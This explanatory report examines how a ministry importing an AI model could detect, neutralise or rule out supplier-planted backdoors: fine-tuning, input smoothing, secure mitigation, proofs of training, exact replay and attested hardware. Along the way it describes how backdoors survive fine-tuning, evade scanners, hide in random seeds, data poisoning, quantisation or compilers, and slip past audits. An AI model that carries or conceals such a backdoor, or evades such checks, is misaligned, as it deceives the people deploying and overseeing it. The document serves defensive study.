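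The ministry can therefore treat a clean scan as strong evidence against a backdoor from an outsider, but as very weak evidence against one from a supplier that works with a foreign service. Suppose the ministry splits its 5 per cent estimate of the risk into 2 per cent for a crude backdoor from an outsider and 3 per cent for one that the supplier has tested against every public scanner. If the detector still catches 90 per cent of the crude backdoors but does no better than chance against the others, a pass lowers the total risk to about 3.3 per cent. Nearly all of that remaining risk comes from the supplier. To reduce it by scanning, the ministry would need a detector that the supplier could not test its backdoor against.

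## Can a backdoor be neutralised without being found?

An inspector who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to make it safe. The ministry could train the model further on clean examples, or leave the weights alone and change how it queries the model. For certain mathematical tasks, a suitable way of querying the model provably removes the effect of any backdoor, even an undetectable one. Nobody has found a comparable method for matching faces or reading documents, so for those tasks the ministry has to rely on methods that only sometimes work.

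### Training the model further

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the model's errors and then moves the weight in the direction that reduces them. The rate at which the errors change with a weight is that weight's gradient, and a weight whose gradient is zero does not change.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a supplier can rewrite any network so that every gradient is zero. The supplier puts three copies of the original side by side and adds a unit that takes a majority vote. The new network gives the same answers as the original, but has one more layer and is about three times as large. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy's vote, so the majority stays the same. The voting unit adds up the three votes, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds 1.5, so small changes to its own weights don't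 change the output either.

An inspector with the weights should notice the three identical copies. Even if the supplier disguised them, a training run should expose them, because their weights would not change on any data, whereas an ordinary network's weights change at the first step. The inspector could then delete two copies and fine-tune the third. The theorem therefore rules out a general proof that fine-tuning removes backdoors, but it doesn't give the supplier a practical way to resist fine-tuning.

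Fine-tuning can also fail without any such trick. The pancake backdoor works whatever output weights the training produces, so retraining those weights does not remove it. The ministry would also have to change the random first layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could be made to survive that.

In practice, the results vary widely. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* fine-tuned the layers that contained its backdoor, making 20 passes over 390 to 730 clean pictures. The last column shows how often the same trigger fools a model with no backdoor.

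| Pictures | Network | Trigger success before | After fine-tuning | On a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 99.5% | over 99% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 99.6% | over 99% | 18.6% |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 75.5% | 71.1% | 28.6% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| House numbers | Vision Transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
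| Traffic signs | Small convolutional | 75.0% | 4.9% | 11.6% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| Traffic signs | Vision Transformer | 70.8% | 56.2% | 1.2% |

Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from the small network trained on traffic signs, but had almost no effect on the same type of network trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers could see the difference because they had the trigger. The ministry doesn't have the trigger, so it can't tell which result in the table would apply to its own model.

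### Newer removal methods

A November news report, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"; Antipov, 2026), describes three newer methods for language models. In some tests they cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to between 0 and 10 per cent.

One method, by Li and Kim, cleans adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a finished model for some task while the model's own weights stay fixed. The method estimates the directions in which the backdoor acts and removes them from the adapter. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports that removing a single direction from each part of the adapter cut the trigger's success to zero in models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. As the title indicates, however, Li and Kim consider the backdoor suppressed, not erased, and also study the conditions under which it can be reactivated.

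*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cleans an adapter within 20 seconds by realigning it with the base model it was built on. The method relies on the base model being trustworthy, so it would suit a ministry that adds a stranger's adapter to a model it already trusts. Here, however, the suspect supplier trained the base model.

Another method in Antipov's report steers the backdoor into a separate block of the network during training, and the developer switches that block off before release. An honest supplier whose training data has been poisoned could use this method, but the ministry can't, because it doesn't control the training.

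The remaining method works without a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different known backdoor in each and looks for components that all of these backdoors changed. The defender then suppresses those components in the suspect model and fine-tunes it briefly to restore its quality.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which the defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. Backdoors for the same task often cause very similar changes inside a model even when their triggers differ, so removing the dummy may weaken the unknown one too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines how far this effect extends. It uses eight backdoors, which do things such as switch the language or force capital letters, and removes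 one at a time while measuring the others.

These last methods suit the ministry best because they need only the weights. They should work on backdoors that share internal mechanisms with the planted ones. A signature verifier written directly into the weights probably shares very few mechanisms with a backdoor that a model learned from examples, so a careful supplier could expect the verifier to survive.

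### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing does not change the model. The ministry runs the model on many copies of a photograph, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. The noisy copies will rarely trigger a backdoor that depends on exact pixel values.

Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, notes from an MIT lecture, set out a guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives the winning answer on a fraction p of the noisy copies. The smoothed answer is then the same for every input within a distance

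R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, about 1.3 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.99. The distance between two inputs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

This is enough to cover the signature trigger in the ministry's photographs. That trigger changes at most 513 numbers, each by the smallest possible step. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the trigger's length is at most about 0.09. With σ at 0.1 and 90 per cent agreement, R is about 0.13.

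The noise-based backdoor has a much larger trigger. It can change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 24/255, so the total change can have a length of up to 5.2. Even with 99 per cent agreement, the ministry would need σ to be about 2.2, which is more than twice the range from black to white and would leave nothing in the picture recognisable.

More computing power helps only slightly. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the Rule of 3 puts p above 0.997, and R is about 2.7σ. Getting the same answer from a million copies would raise R only to about 4.5σ.

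Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a similar defence in 2022 and found that it depends on the defender knowing how large the trigger can be. A supplier who knows how much noise the ministry adds can design a larger trigger, or one that spreads its changes differently. In extreme cases, the noise needed to block the trigger would also make the model useless on ordinary inputs. This is true of the pancake network, where noise far shorter than the key already scrambles the answers.

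The guarantee also means only that the answer stays the same for nearby inputs, so the answer can be wrong for all of them. If the supplier corrupts the model's answers to every input around a chosen photograph, all the noisy copies give the corrupted answer. The celebrity backdoor works this way because its trigger is the person's face, which stays recognisable when a little noise is added.

### Correcting a program with random questions

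Smoothing runs the model on inputs near the suspicious one, where the supplier may have corrupted the outputs. The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues instead adapts random self-reduction, an idea from the 1980s, to run the model on random inputs and compute the wanted output from the results.

Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts modulo n, which means keeping only the remainder after division by n. It gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of questions. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and uses the program three times:

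1. Add u to x.
2. Subtract u from y.
3. Add the two results.

The two uses of u cancel out, leaving x + y. With n = 100, x = 37, y = 85 and u = 58, the program should return 95, then 27, then 22, which is the remainder when 122 is divided by 100. The program may always get 37 + 85 wrong, but the user never asks for that sum directly. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, so if n is large and the user repeats the procedure with new values of u, the most common result is almost certainly correct.

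The example relies on errors that are scattered at random. A dishonest supplier could instead make the program give wrong answers whenever the first number is 37. If n is 100, that affects only about 1 per cent of questions, but it spoils step 1 every time.

The user can defeat this supplier only if each question, taken alone, is completely random. Suppose the correct function f satisfies f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for numbers modulo n. The user can then pick u at random, ask the program for f(u) and f(x − u), and add the answers to get f(x). Both u and x − u are equally likely to be any number modulo n, so if the program is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 2 per cent. This holds for every x, including one that the supplier deliberately corrupted.

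### What secure mitigation means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a mitigator as an efficient procedure that can query the suspect model and draw honest labelled examples. A global mitigator produces a complete new model, while a local one takes a single input and produces an answer for it.

Security depends on an ideal distribution of models that the ministry would be happy to use, such as those it might get by doing the training itself. The ministry chooses this distribution, which can depend on the task but not on the suspect model. A mitigator is secure if, for every suspect model with good average accuracy, it outputs a model that is also accurate and is nearly indistinguishable from a draw from the ideal distribution. The supplier's choice among accurate models therefore has almost no effect on what the ministry ends up using.

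The definition requires no trust in the supplier. The ministry can check the suspect model's average accuracy with an ordinary test set. However, it must assume that the correct answers follow a certain kind of pattern, and the 2024 paper shows that no mitigator can work for every possible task. The mitigator must also use far fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the ministry could discard the suspect model and train its own.

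### Three kinds of task where it works

The global mitigator applies to inputs made of n yes-or-no entries. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which indicates whether the number of "yes" entries in some group is odd or even. A function is Fourier-heavy if all its non-zero weights are reasonably large.

Each parity's weight is an average over all inputs, so a backdoor that changes few answers hardly changes any weight. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can therefore find the important parities by querying the suspect model. The mitigator keeps the list of parities, discards the suspect model's weights and estimates new ones from honest examples. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list, so the supplier cannot influence the result.

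Suppose the correct answer depends on 10 of n = 1,024 entries. The known method for learning such rules from examples takes roughly n^(log n) steps, or 2¹⁰⁰ here. The mitigator needs a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n, because the suspect model already encodes which entries matter. However, the suspect model's error rate can be at most about 1/n², or one in a million, ignoring constants.

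The local mitigators apply to models with numerical outputs, such as a risk score. In the simplest case, the correct score is close to a linear function of n numbers in the traveller's record. To find the score for a record x\*, the mitigator draws two random points on a line through x\*, chosen so that each point alone is a uniformly random record. It runs the suspect model on both points and extends the straight line through the two scores to get a value at x\*. It repeats this many times and takes the median of these values.

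The number of queries does not depend on n, and the method needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n of them. But the method magnifies small errors. In many dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies near its surface. If x\* is at the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, half of all random points lie more than 99.3 per cent of the way out. The two points are therefore close together and far from x\*, so a small error in either score causes a large error in the score extrapolated to x\*. To get a score accurate to within 1 point, the ministry needs a suspect model accurate to within 0.0005 of a point on most inputs.

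The supplier can still choose where the answer falls within that final margin of 1 point, which could matter for a traveller whose correct score is just above the threshold for questioning. If the errors in the true labels are harmless noise, a more elaborate version prevents the supplier from shifting the average answer and magnifies errors slightly less.

The same approach works for polynomials, which can include squares and products of the numbers. A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 points on the line. For degree 2, if the correct values one, two and three steps from x\* are a, b and c, the value at x\* is 3a − 3b + c. For example, if the value t steps from x\* is t² + 1, then a, b and c are 2, 5 and 10, and the formula gives 6 − 15 + 10 = 1, which is the value at t = 0.

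Alam and Saalmann describe an older, exact version for whole numbers modulo a prime. For degree 2, each estimate is right at least two thirds of the time, even if the answers are wrong on up to one input in nine. With n decimal numbers and degree d, errors can grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)^d, ignoring constant factors. For 100 numbers and degree 2, that is 160,000.

### Why faces and text are harder

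All of these mitigators rely on a known mathematical pattern in the correct answers. A local mitigator for face matching would have to turn one traveller's photograph into several others, each as ordinary as a random traveller's, whose correct results together determine the result for the original. Nobody knows how to do this. Blending two portraits produces a picture of neither person, and knowing whether two strangers are on the watchlist does not reveal whether a third is.

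The theorems for linear and polynomial scores also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Photographs aren't distributed this way, since almost every random list of 76,800 pixel values looks like static. Text has similar problems, and Alam and Saalmann list it as an open question whether natural language has any useful random self-reduction.

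Some tasks with a suitable structure are easy enough for the ministry to learn without the supplier. If a risk score is a linear function of 40 numbers, a few hundred trustworthy examples will usually be enough to fit it. Mitigation is most valuable when the pattern is simple enough for it to use but hard to learn from examples, as with the rule that uses 10 of 1,024 entries.

### Judging one input at a time

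The ministry could also wait until a traveller arrives and then decide whether that particular input is a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* analyses this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a clean model f from some class of models.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f\* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x\* but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
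4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose both the trigger and two models that differ on only one or two inputs, the attacker could make either model the "clean" one, and the defender would have no basis for deciding which was backdoored.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, which measures how flexible the models are. It is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can assign yes and no in every possible combination. For example, under the rule "stop anyone whose luggage weighs more than c kilograms", changing c can produce either answer for one traveller. But no value of c stops a traveller with lighter luggage and lets one with heavier luggage through, so the VC dimension is 1.

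The defender's best chance of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) )

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defence therefore works reliably if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, and becomes guesswork if it is not.

To defend against a possible backdoor, the ministry runs the suspect model on random inputs and uses its answers to predict the answer for the traveller at the gate. It repeats this with new random samples and rejects the traveller's input if most of the predictions disagree with the model's actual answer. With a VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 inputs in each sample, each prediction is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, each sample also has at most a 1 per cent chance of containing an affected input.

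The threshold exists because the sample must be large compared with the VC dimension, so that the prediction is good, but small compared with 1/ε, so that it misses the backdoor. If the backdoor affects too many inputs or the models are too flexible, no sample size meets both conditions.

It also follows that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of models from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. The converse is false, because some classes are easier to defend than to learn. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to follow the input down the tree once and check whether it reaches a very long branch. Ordinary inputs seldom do, but a backdoor that affects few inputs usually has to be on one.

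For a face matcher, the general defence would mean training a new network on the old one's answers. The new network would not pick up the old one's signature backdoor, because ordinary photographs never activate it. But the ministry imported the model because it could not train one, and no one has proved that deep networks are efficiently learnable in the sense the defence requires.

### Why no defence works for every program

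If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient defence can exist for circuits of moderate size. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The key must also be one that can be "punctured" at a single input, giving a reduced key that computes the function everywhere else but reveals nothing about the output at the punctured input.

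The attacker's clean model is an obfuscated program that computes the function. After a trigger input is chosen at random, the attacker punctures the key at that input, hard-codes the wrong answer for it and obfuscates the new program.

The defender can't tell the two cases apart. A program with the full key behaves exactly like one with the punctured key and the right answer written in, so obfuscation hides the difference. With only the punctured key, nobody can feasibly tell the right answer from the wrong one, so the defender also won't notice if the wrong answer replaces the right one.

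A defender with unlimited computing power would still succeed, because the VC dimension of these circuits is moderate and the backdoor affects only one input. The proof also depends on a clean model whose answers look random. The proof rules out a defence that works for every circuit, but a face matcher follows patterns that a defence might be able to use.

### Which assumptions fit the border?

The two theories of defence make nearly opposite assumptions about what the attacker controls.

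| | Secure mitigation | Run-time game |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task? | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the targeted input? | The attacker | Chance |
| Must the correct answers fit the model class exactly? | No, some noise is allowed | Yes |
| Does the defender get honest labelled examples? | In some constructions | No |
| What access does the defender have? | Queries only | The full description |
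| What must the defender produce? | A standard answer that is accurate on average | A verdict on whether the input is the trigger |

Secure mitigation fits the ministry's situation better than the run-time game does, because the ministry chooses the task and the supplier chooses whom to help. The run-time game is closer to the case of a supplier who must plant a backdoor for whichever customer comes along, with that person's unaltered face as the trigger. It does not cover a supplier who uses a key to craft inputs later. In one respect, though, it is more favourable to the ministry, since the defender doesn't need honest labels, which can be hard to collect for rare events such as a watchlist match.

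### When mitigation is easier than detection

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two ways of handling a malicious input. If the model's answer would be wrong, a detector can only raise an alarm, while a mitigator may either raise an alarm or supply a correct answer of its own.

For classification, where each input has one right answer, a task provably has a successful detector exactly when it has a successful mitigator. A detector counts as a mitigator because the defender can use the model's own answer whenever there is no alarm. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares the mitigator's answer with the model's and raises an alarm if they differ.

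The comparison fails for generative tasks, which can have many right answers. Two good summaries of a visa file will be worded differently, so a difference doesn't indicate an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task that has a mitigator but no detector, assuming certain advanced cryptographic tools exist.

Questions in this task have levels of difficulty, and every correct answer is itself a harder question. A model trained on K examples can handle questions only up to some level. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until the model fails, which takes about √K rounds. Encryption hides the level, so the detector can't tell the question that defeats the model from an ordinary one. The mitigator doesn't need to know the level. It uses about √K fresh examples to do the extra work directly on the encrypted question. If K is a million, that is about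 1,000 examples, ignoring constants.

The task is artificial, but it shows that extra computation when a model answers can provide protection that no detector can. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch et al., 2025) proves that every learning task has a defence, a watermark, or an attack that fools every defender of limited size while looking like ordinary inputs. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, a later version of the paper by Gluch and Goldwasser, shows that learnable classification tasks must have either such an attack or a defence if the stronger side's resources are roughly the square of its opponent's.

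Gluch and Goldwasser assume an honest trainer and note that the equivalence for classifiers may fail with a dishonest one. If the ministry had a secure mitigator for an imported classifier, it could still compare the mitigator's answers with the classifier's and question any traveller for whom they differed. Honest mistakes would cause some of these differences, so a single difference would not prove that the supplier had planted a backdoor.

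## Can the supplier prove that the model was trained honestly?

The ministry could check how the supplier made the model instead of examining or repairing the finished version. If the supplier can prove that the weights came from running an agreed program on agreed data, the ministry knows that nobody edited them afterwards. Such proofs exist, but the most rigorous kind is practical only for small models. Even a perfect proof would not show whether the data and the program were trustworthy.

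### The steps of a proof of training

Proofs of training rely on cryptographic hashes, which turn any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. By publishing a fingerprint, the supplier commits to a file without revealing it. The proof then has five steps:

1. The supplier publishes fingerprints of the training data, the training program and, if it builds on an existing model, the starting weights.
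2. The two sides settle which random numbers the program will use.
3. The supplier trains the model and records a fingerprint of the weights at regular intervals.
4. The supplier proves that each recorded set of weights follows from the one before, or someone else repeats the calculation and compares the results.
5. The ministry checks that the file it received matches the last fingerprint.

### Who picks the random numbers?

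Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and to shuffle the examples. A supplier that picks these numbers can backdoor the model and still produce a valid proof. The pancake backdoor, for example, requires tampering only with the random numbers, so step 4 does not detect it.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the buyer supplies the random numbers, the supplier proves that it drew them fairly, or several servers generate them jointly.

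The first is the simplest for the ministry. It can send a seed of 256 random bits, which a standard generator expands into all the numbers the program needs. It should wait until the supplier has committed to the data and the program, so that the supplier can't adapt them to the seed. If the numbers are drawn fairly, the chance that all 1,200 directions in the pancake network fit any given key to within 0.01 is about 1 in 10²⁰³⁹.

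For the second remedy, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way for a trainer to commit verifiably to a seed before training. A supplier that chose its own seed could still try many and keep the best. But this would give it little control over the output of a standard random number generator, because a trillion tries would usually turn up nothing rarer than about a one-in-a-trillion coincidence.

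Joint generation suits a model that several states want to buy, because none of them has to trust another's seed. Each party picks a random string of bits and publishes the string's fingerprint. When all the fingerprints are public, the parties reveal their strings and combine them into one seed, writing 1 in each position where an odd number of strings have a 1. If the ministry's string is 0110 and the supplier's is 1011, the seed is 1101. One honest party is enough to make the seed random, because the others had to commit to their strings before they saw that party's. The parties also need a rule for anyone who refuses to reveal a string after seeing the others.

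### Proving each step with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets the ministry check that a calculation is correct without seeing the private data in it. Neural networks mostly multiply and add, and a method called sumcheck lets the ministry verify a very large sum without adding it up itself.

Suppose the supplier claims that the four values of f(x, y) = 1 + x + 2y + 3xy, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 13. It first adds up over y only, which gives 4 + 5x. The ministry checks that the values of this formula at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 13 (4 + 9). It then picks a random number for x, say 5, and asks the supplier to justify the result, 29, in the same way. A supplier that falsely claimed a total of 14 would need a different formula, such as 4 + 6x, which gives 34 at x = 5. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, so a random x almost always leaves the supplier with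 another false value to justify. When no variables are left, the ministry checks the last value against the committed data. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

The proof requires little work from the ministry but an enormous amount from the supplier. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems calculate with numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For a single step of light fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion weights, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total and fits on one GPU only because it works through the layers one at a time.

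*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the systems that prove training itself. The largest full network in the comparison is an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 882 seconds to prove each training step for this network, and the proof takes 0.13 seconds to check. Each step covers 16 images, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024). At that speed, proving a single pass over a million images would take about 21 months.

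Proofs for much larger models cover only part of the training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the fine-tuning of language models with up to 13 billion weights, but this fine-tuning changes only a small adapter and leaves the base model fixed. According to Xia and colleagues, each step takes two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the supplier also trained the base model, this proof does not rule out a backdoor there.

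Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by proving test results instead of training. The supplier commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it cannot tune the model to the test. The supplier then proves how well the committed model did. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, the main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove. However, a model with a signature backdoor would get the same score as a clean one, and the researchers warn against reading the certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance.

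Most proof systems also check a rounded version of the training, so the ministry would have to use the weights from that version. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical method for proving that a result is close to the exact one. Such a proof may not rule out a backdoor, because a supplier might hide small changes to the weights within the permitted error.

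### Running the training again

Repeating the training on another computer needs no advanced cryptography, but the results seldom match exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when it adds from left to right and 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. Different GPUs add in different orders, and over many training steps the rounding differences produce different weights.

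Early methods accepted small differences between the trainer's results and the verifier's, and attackers learned to forge training records that stayed within the tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues made the results identical. The trainer and the verifier both calculate with extra digits and then round, and the trainer records which way it rounded whenever a value was close to the boundary. This gave exact matches across three types of GPU for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

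Exact matching also makes disputes easy to settle. If the auditor's final fingerprint differs from the supplier's, the two compare fingerprints from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the half that contains the first mismatch, and so on. For a run of 80,957 steps, 17 comparisons find the first disputed step, and a judge needs to repeat only that step.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar procedure with two or more trainers who all do the same job. The procedure narrows a dispute to a single operation within the step, which the referee can check with about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The ministry gets the right model if at least one trainer is honest, but accepts a wrong one if they are all dishonest. The software that makes results match across machines added about 60 per cent to the training time of a model with 1 billion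 weights.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest complete training run that outsiders can repeat exactly. The company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. It published the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a tool that lets anyone replay any step on ordinary hardware. All the random numbers come from one seed, 42. Training with the reproducible software was about five times slower than optimised ordinary training, or nearly seven times slower with fingerprinting after every step.

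Replaying a sample of the steps would not be enough to exclude a backdoor. A supplier could train honestly for all but one of 80,957 steps and swap in altered weights at that one. Auditors who replayed a random 1 per cent of the steps would have a 1 per cent chance of catching the swap. To be sure of catching it, they would have to replay every step, which takes about as much computing as the original run. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the work among many independent auditors, so the ministry would need to know that a trustworthy auditor had checked each step.

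Choi and colleagues offer a test that needs less computation. Models tend to overfit temporarily to the examples they have just seen, so a checkpoint should do unusually well on the data that the supplier claims to have used last. The test caught a wide variety of forged records, but its evidence is statistical, and Donaghy and colleagues point out that it could miss a handful of poisoned examples.

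### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to read or alter. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, with a key that only genuine chips hold. The attestation would confirm to the ministry that a program with a certain fingerprint read certain data and produced certain weights.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for language models, built on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The system covers training, fine-tuning and compression. Training data rarely fit in protected memory, so the system fingerprints each record as the program reads it. The researchers report an overhead of less than 11 per cent for common operations. They aimed for low overhead relative to other work in the protected area, so the total overhead relative to plain training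 may be higher.

Training a model entirely inside a protected area is often impractical, especially on older GPUs that lack one. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps only the random numbers, the model's state and the checking program in the protected area. An ordinary GPU does the heavy calculation, and the protected processor recomputes a random sample of its work. This prevents the supplier from controlling the random numbers, but sampling again leaves a chance of missing a single false step.

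Attestation is weakest against the owner of the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a device between a computer's memory modules and their slots to extract secrets. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker gets the attestation key from even one GPU, since the attacker could then sign statements about training that never happened. Guards at a data centre make such attacks harder, but a supplier that trains in its own data centre controls the guards. The ministry could ask the supplier to train in a data centre that neither of them controls, though the ministry would still have to trust the chip makers.

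| Method | Largest model shown | Extra cost | What the ministry has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training (Kaizen) | 10.1 million weights | About 15 minutes per step | Hardness assumptions |
| Zero-knowledge proof of adapter training | 13 billion weights, mostly fixed | About 1,000 times plain training | Hardness assumptions and the base model |
| Competing trainers with a referee (Verde) | 1 billion weights | 60%, and at least one more full run | One of the trainers |
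| Exact replay (Open-1B) | 1.6 billion weights | 5 to 7 times plain training, and a full replay | Auditors who together cover every step |
| Attested hardware (PAL\*M) | Language models on an H100 | Under 11% for common operations | The chip makers and whoever guards the machine |

A supplier could therefore train a small or medium-sized face matcher today in a way that can be repeated exactly. For a large language model, attested hardware is the only method in the table whose cost a commercial supplier would probably accept.

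### What a perfect proof leaves open

A proof of training confirms which data the supplier used, but the data may be poisoned. Open-1B's training collection has 332 million documents. If someone had added 250 poisoned ones, which was enough to implant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, they would make up less than one in a million. Anyone could download the poisoned documents with the rest, and every replayed training step would still match the supplier's record.

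Finding them is even harder if the supplier keeps the data secret. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a proof system called ZkAudit lets auditors request any calculation on the hidden data and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. The ministry could ask how many documents contain a trigger phrase, but it would have to guess the phrase first.

The agreed program can also contain the backdoor. Its last step might attach a signature verifier to the network, and the proof would correctly certify that the supplier had attached it. Somebody therefore has to read the program and understand why each part is there. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that verified training deals only with a supplier who provides computing power and follows the buyer's instructions. They leave open the harder case, in which the supplier also provides the expertise. The ministry faces this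 harder case, since it imports the model partly because it doesn't know how to design one.

Many suppliers will refuse to take part. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes ways to verify large training runs, predicts that developers will be unwilling to reveal their data, weights and settings. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the data and weights but not the training method, which for some suppliers is the most valuable secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the method can't be hidden because anyone who checks the proof needs to know what procedure it is about.

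### Retraining from published data

If the supplier has published everything, the ministry can train the model itself. Most free models don't allow this. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish open-weight models, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, from models such as OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia, whose developers also released the data and the recipe. The ministry can inspect and run an open-weight model but cannot repeat its training.

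Retraining removes any backdoor that the supplier put in the random numbers or the finished weights, because the ministry uses its own random numbers and discards the supplier's weights. The new weights don't need to match the supplier's, so the ministry can use ordinary fast software. A backdoor planted through poisoned data or a malicious training recipe would still carry over into the new model.

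The computing cost is easy to estimate. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Donaghy and colleagues reached about 40 per cent of that speed with ordinary software on a single eight-GPU machine. The table uses an assumed price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour. The figures for the two larger models assume the same 40 per cent efficiency, while the figure for the smallest uses the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on 48 GPUs.

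| Model | GPU-hours | Computing cost | Time on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion weights, 400 billion tokens | 4,700 | $14,000 | 5 hours |
| 70 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million | $13 million | 6 months |
| 700 billion weights, 30 trillion tokens | 88 million | $260 million | 10 years |

Staff, storage and failed runs would raise these figures, perhaps several times over for a state that has never trained a large model. Many governments could still afford the middle row, especially if several shared the cost. A face matcher costs far less to train than a large language model, so the obstacle is more likely to be the data, because the training photographs show real people and the supplier may have no right to pass them on.

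The ministry may also have to accept a weaker model. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for a comparable OLMo model trained on ten times as much text. Both are much weaker than the best closed models.

### Changes after the certificate

A certificate for a file of weights covers only that file, and the ministry will rarely run the file as it arrived. Engineers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, to run it on cheaper hardware. Many different sets of weights round to the same compressed set. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich used this to build language models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code or inserted advertising after users compressed them with standard tools. An inspector who tested only the original file would not have tested the compressed model in service.

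Compilation, which translates a model into instructions for a particular chip, is another opportunity to insert a backdoor. In 2022, a team that included University of Cambridge researchers demonstrated a backdoor that a dishonest compiler inserts, leaving no trace in the training data or the original weights. The ministry can reduce the risks from compression and compilation by doing both itself with tools it trusts and testing the result. An update from the supplier replaces the weights, so the old certificate no longer applies.

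If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the ministry cannot check which model file is in use. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that a provider can fine-tune a model faithfully and still misbehave when it answers queries. Their system records fingerprints during both fine-tuning and query answering, and the client later uses attested hardware to recompute randomly chosen parts.

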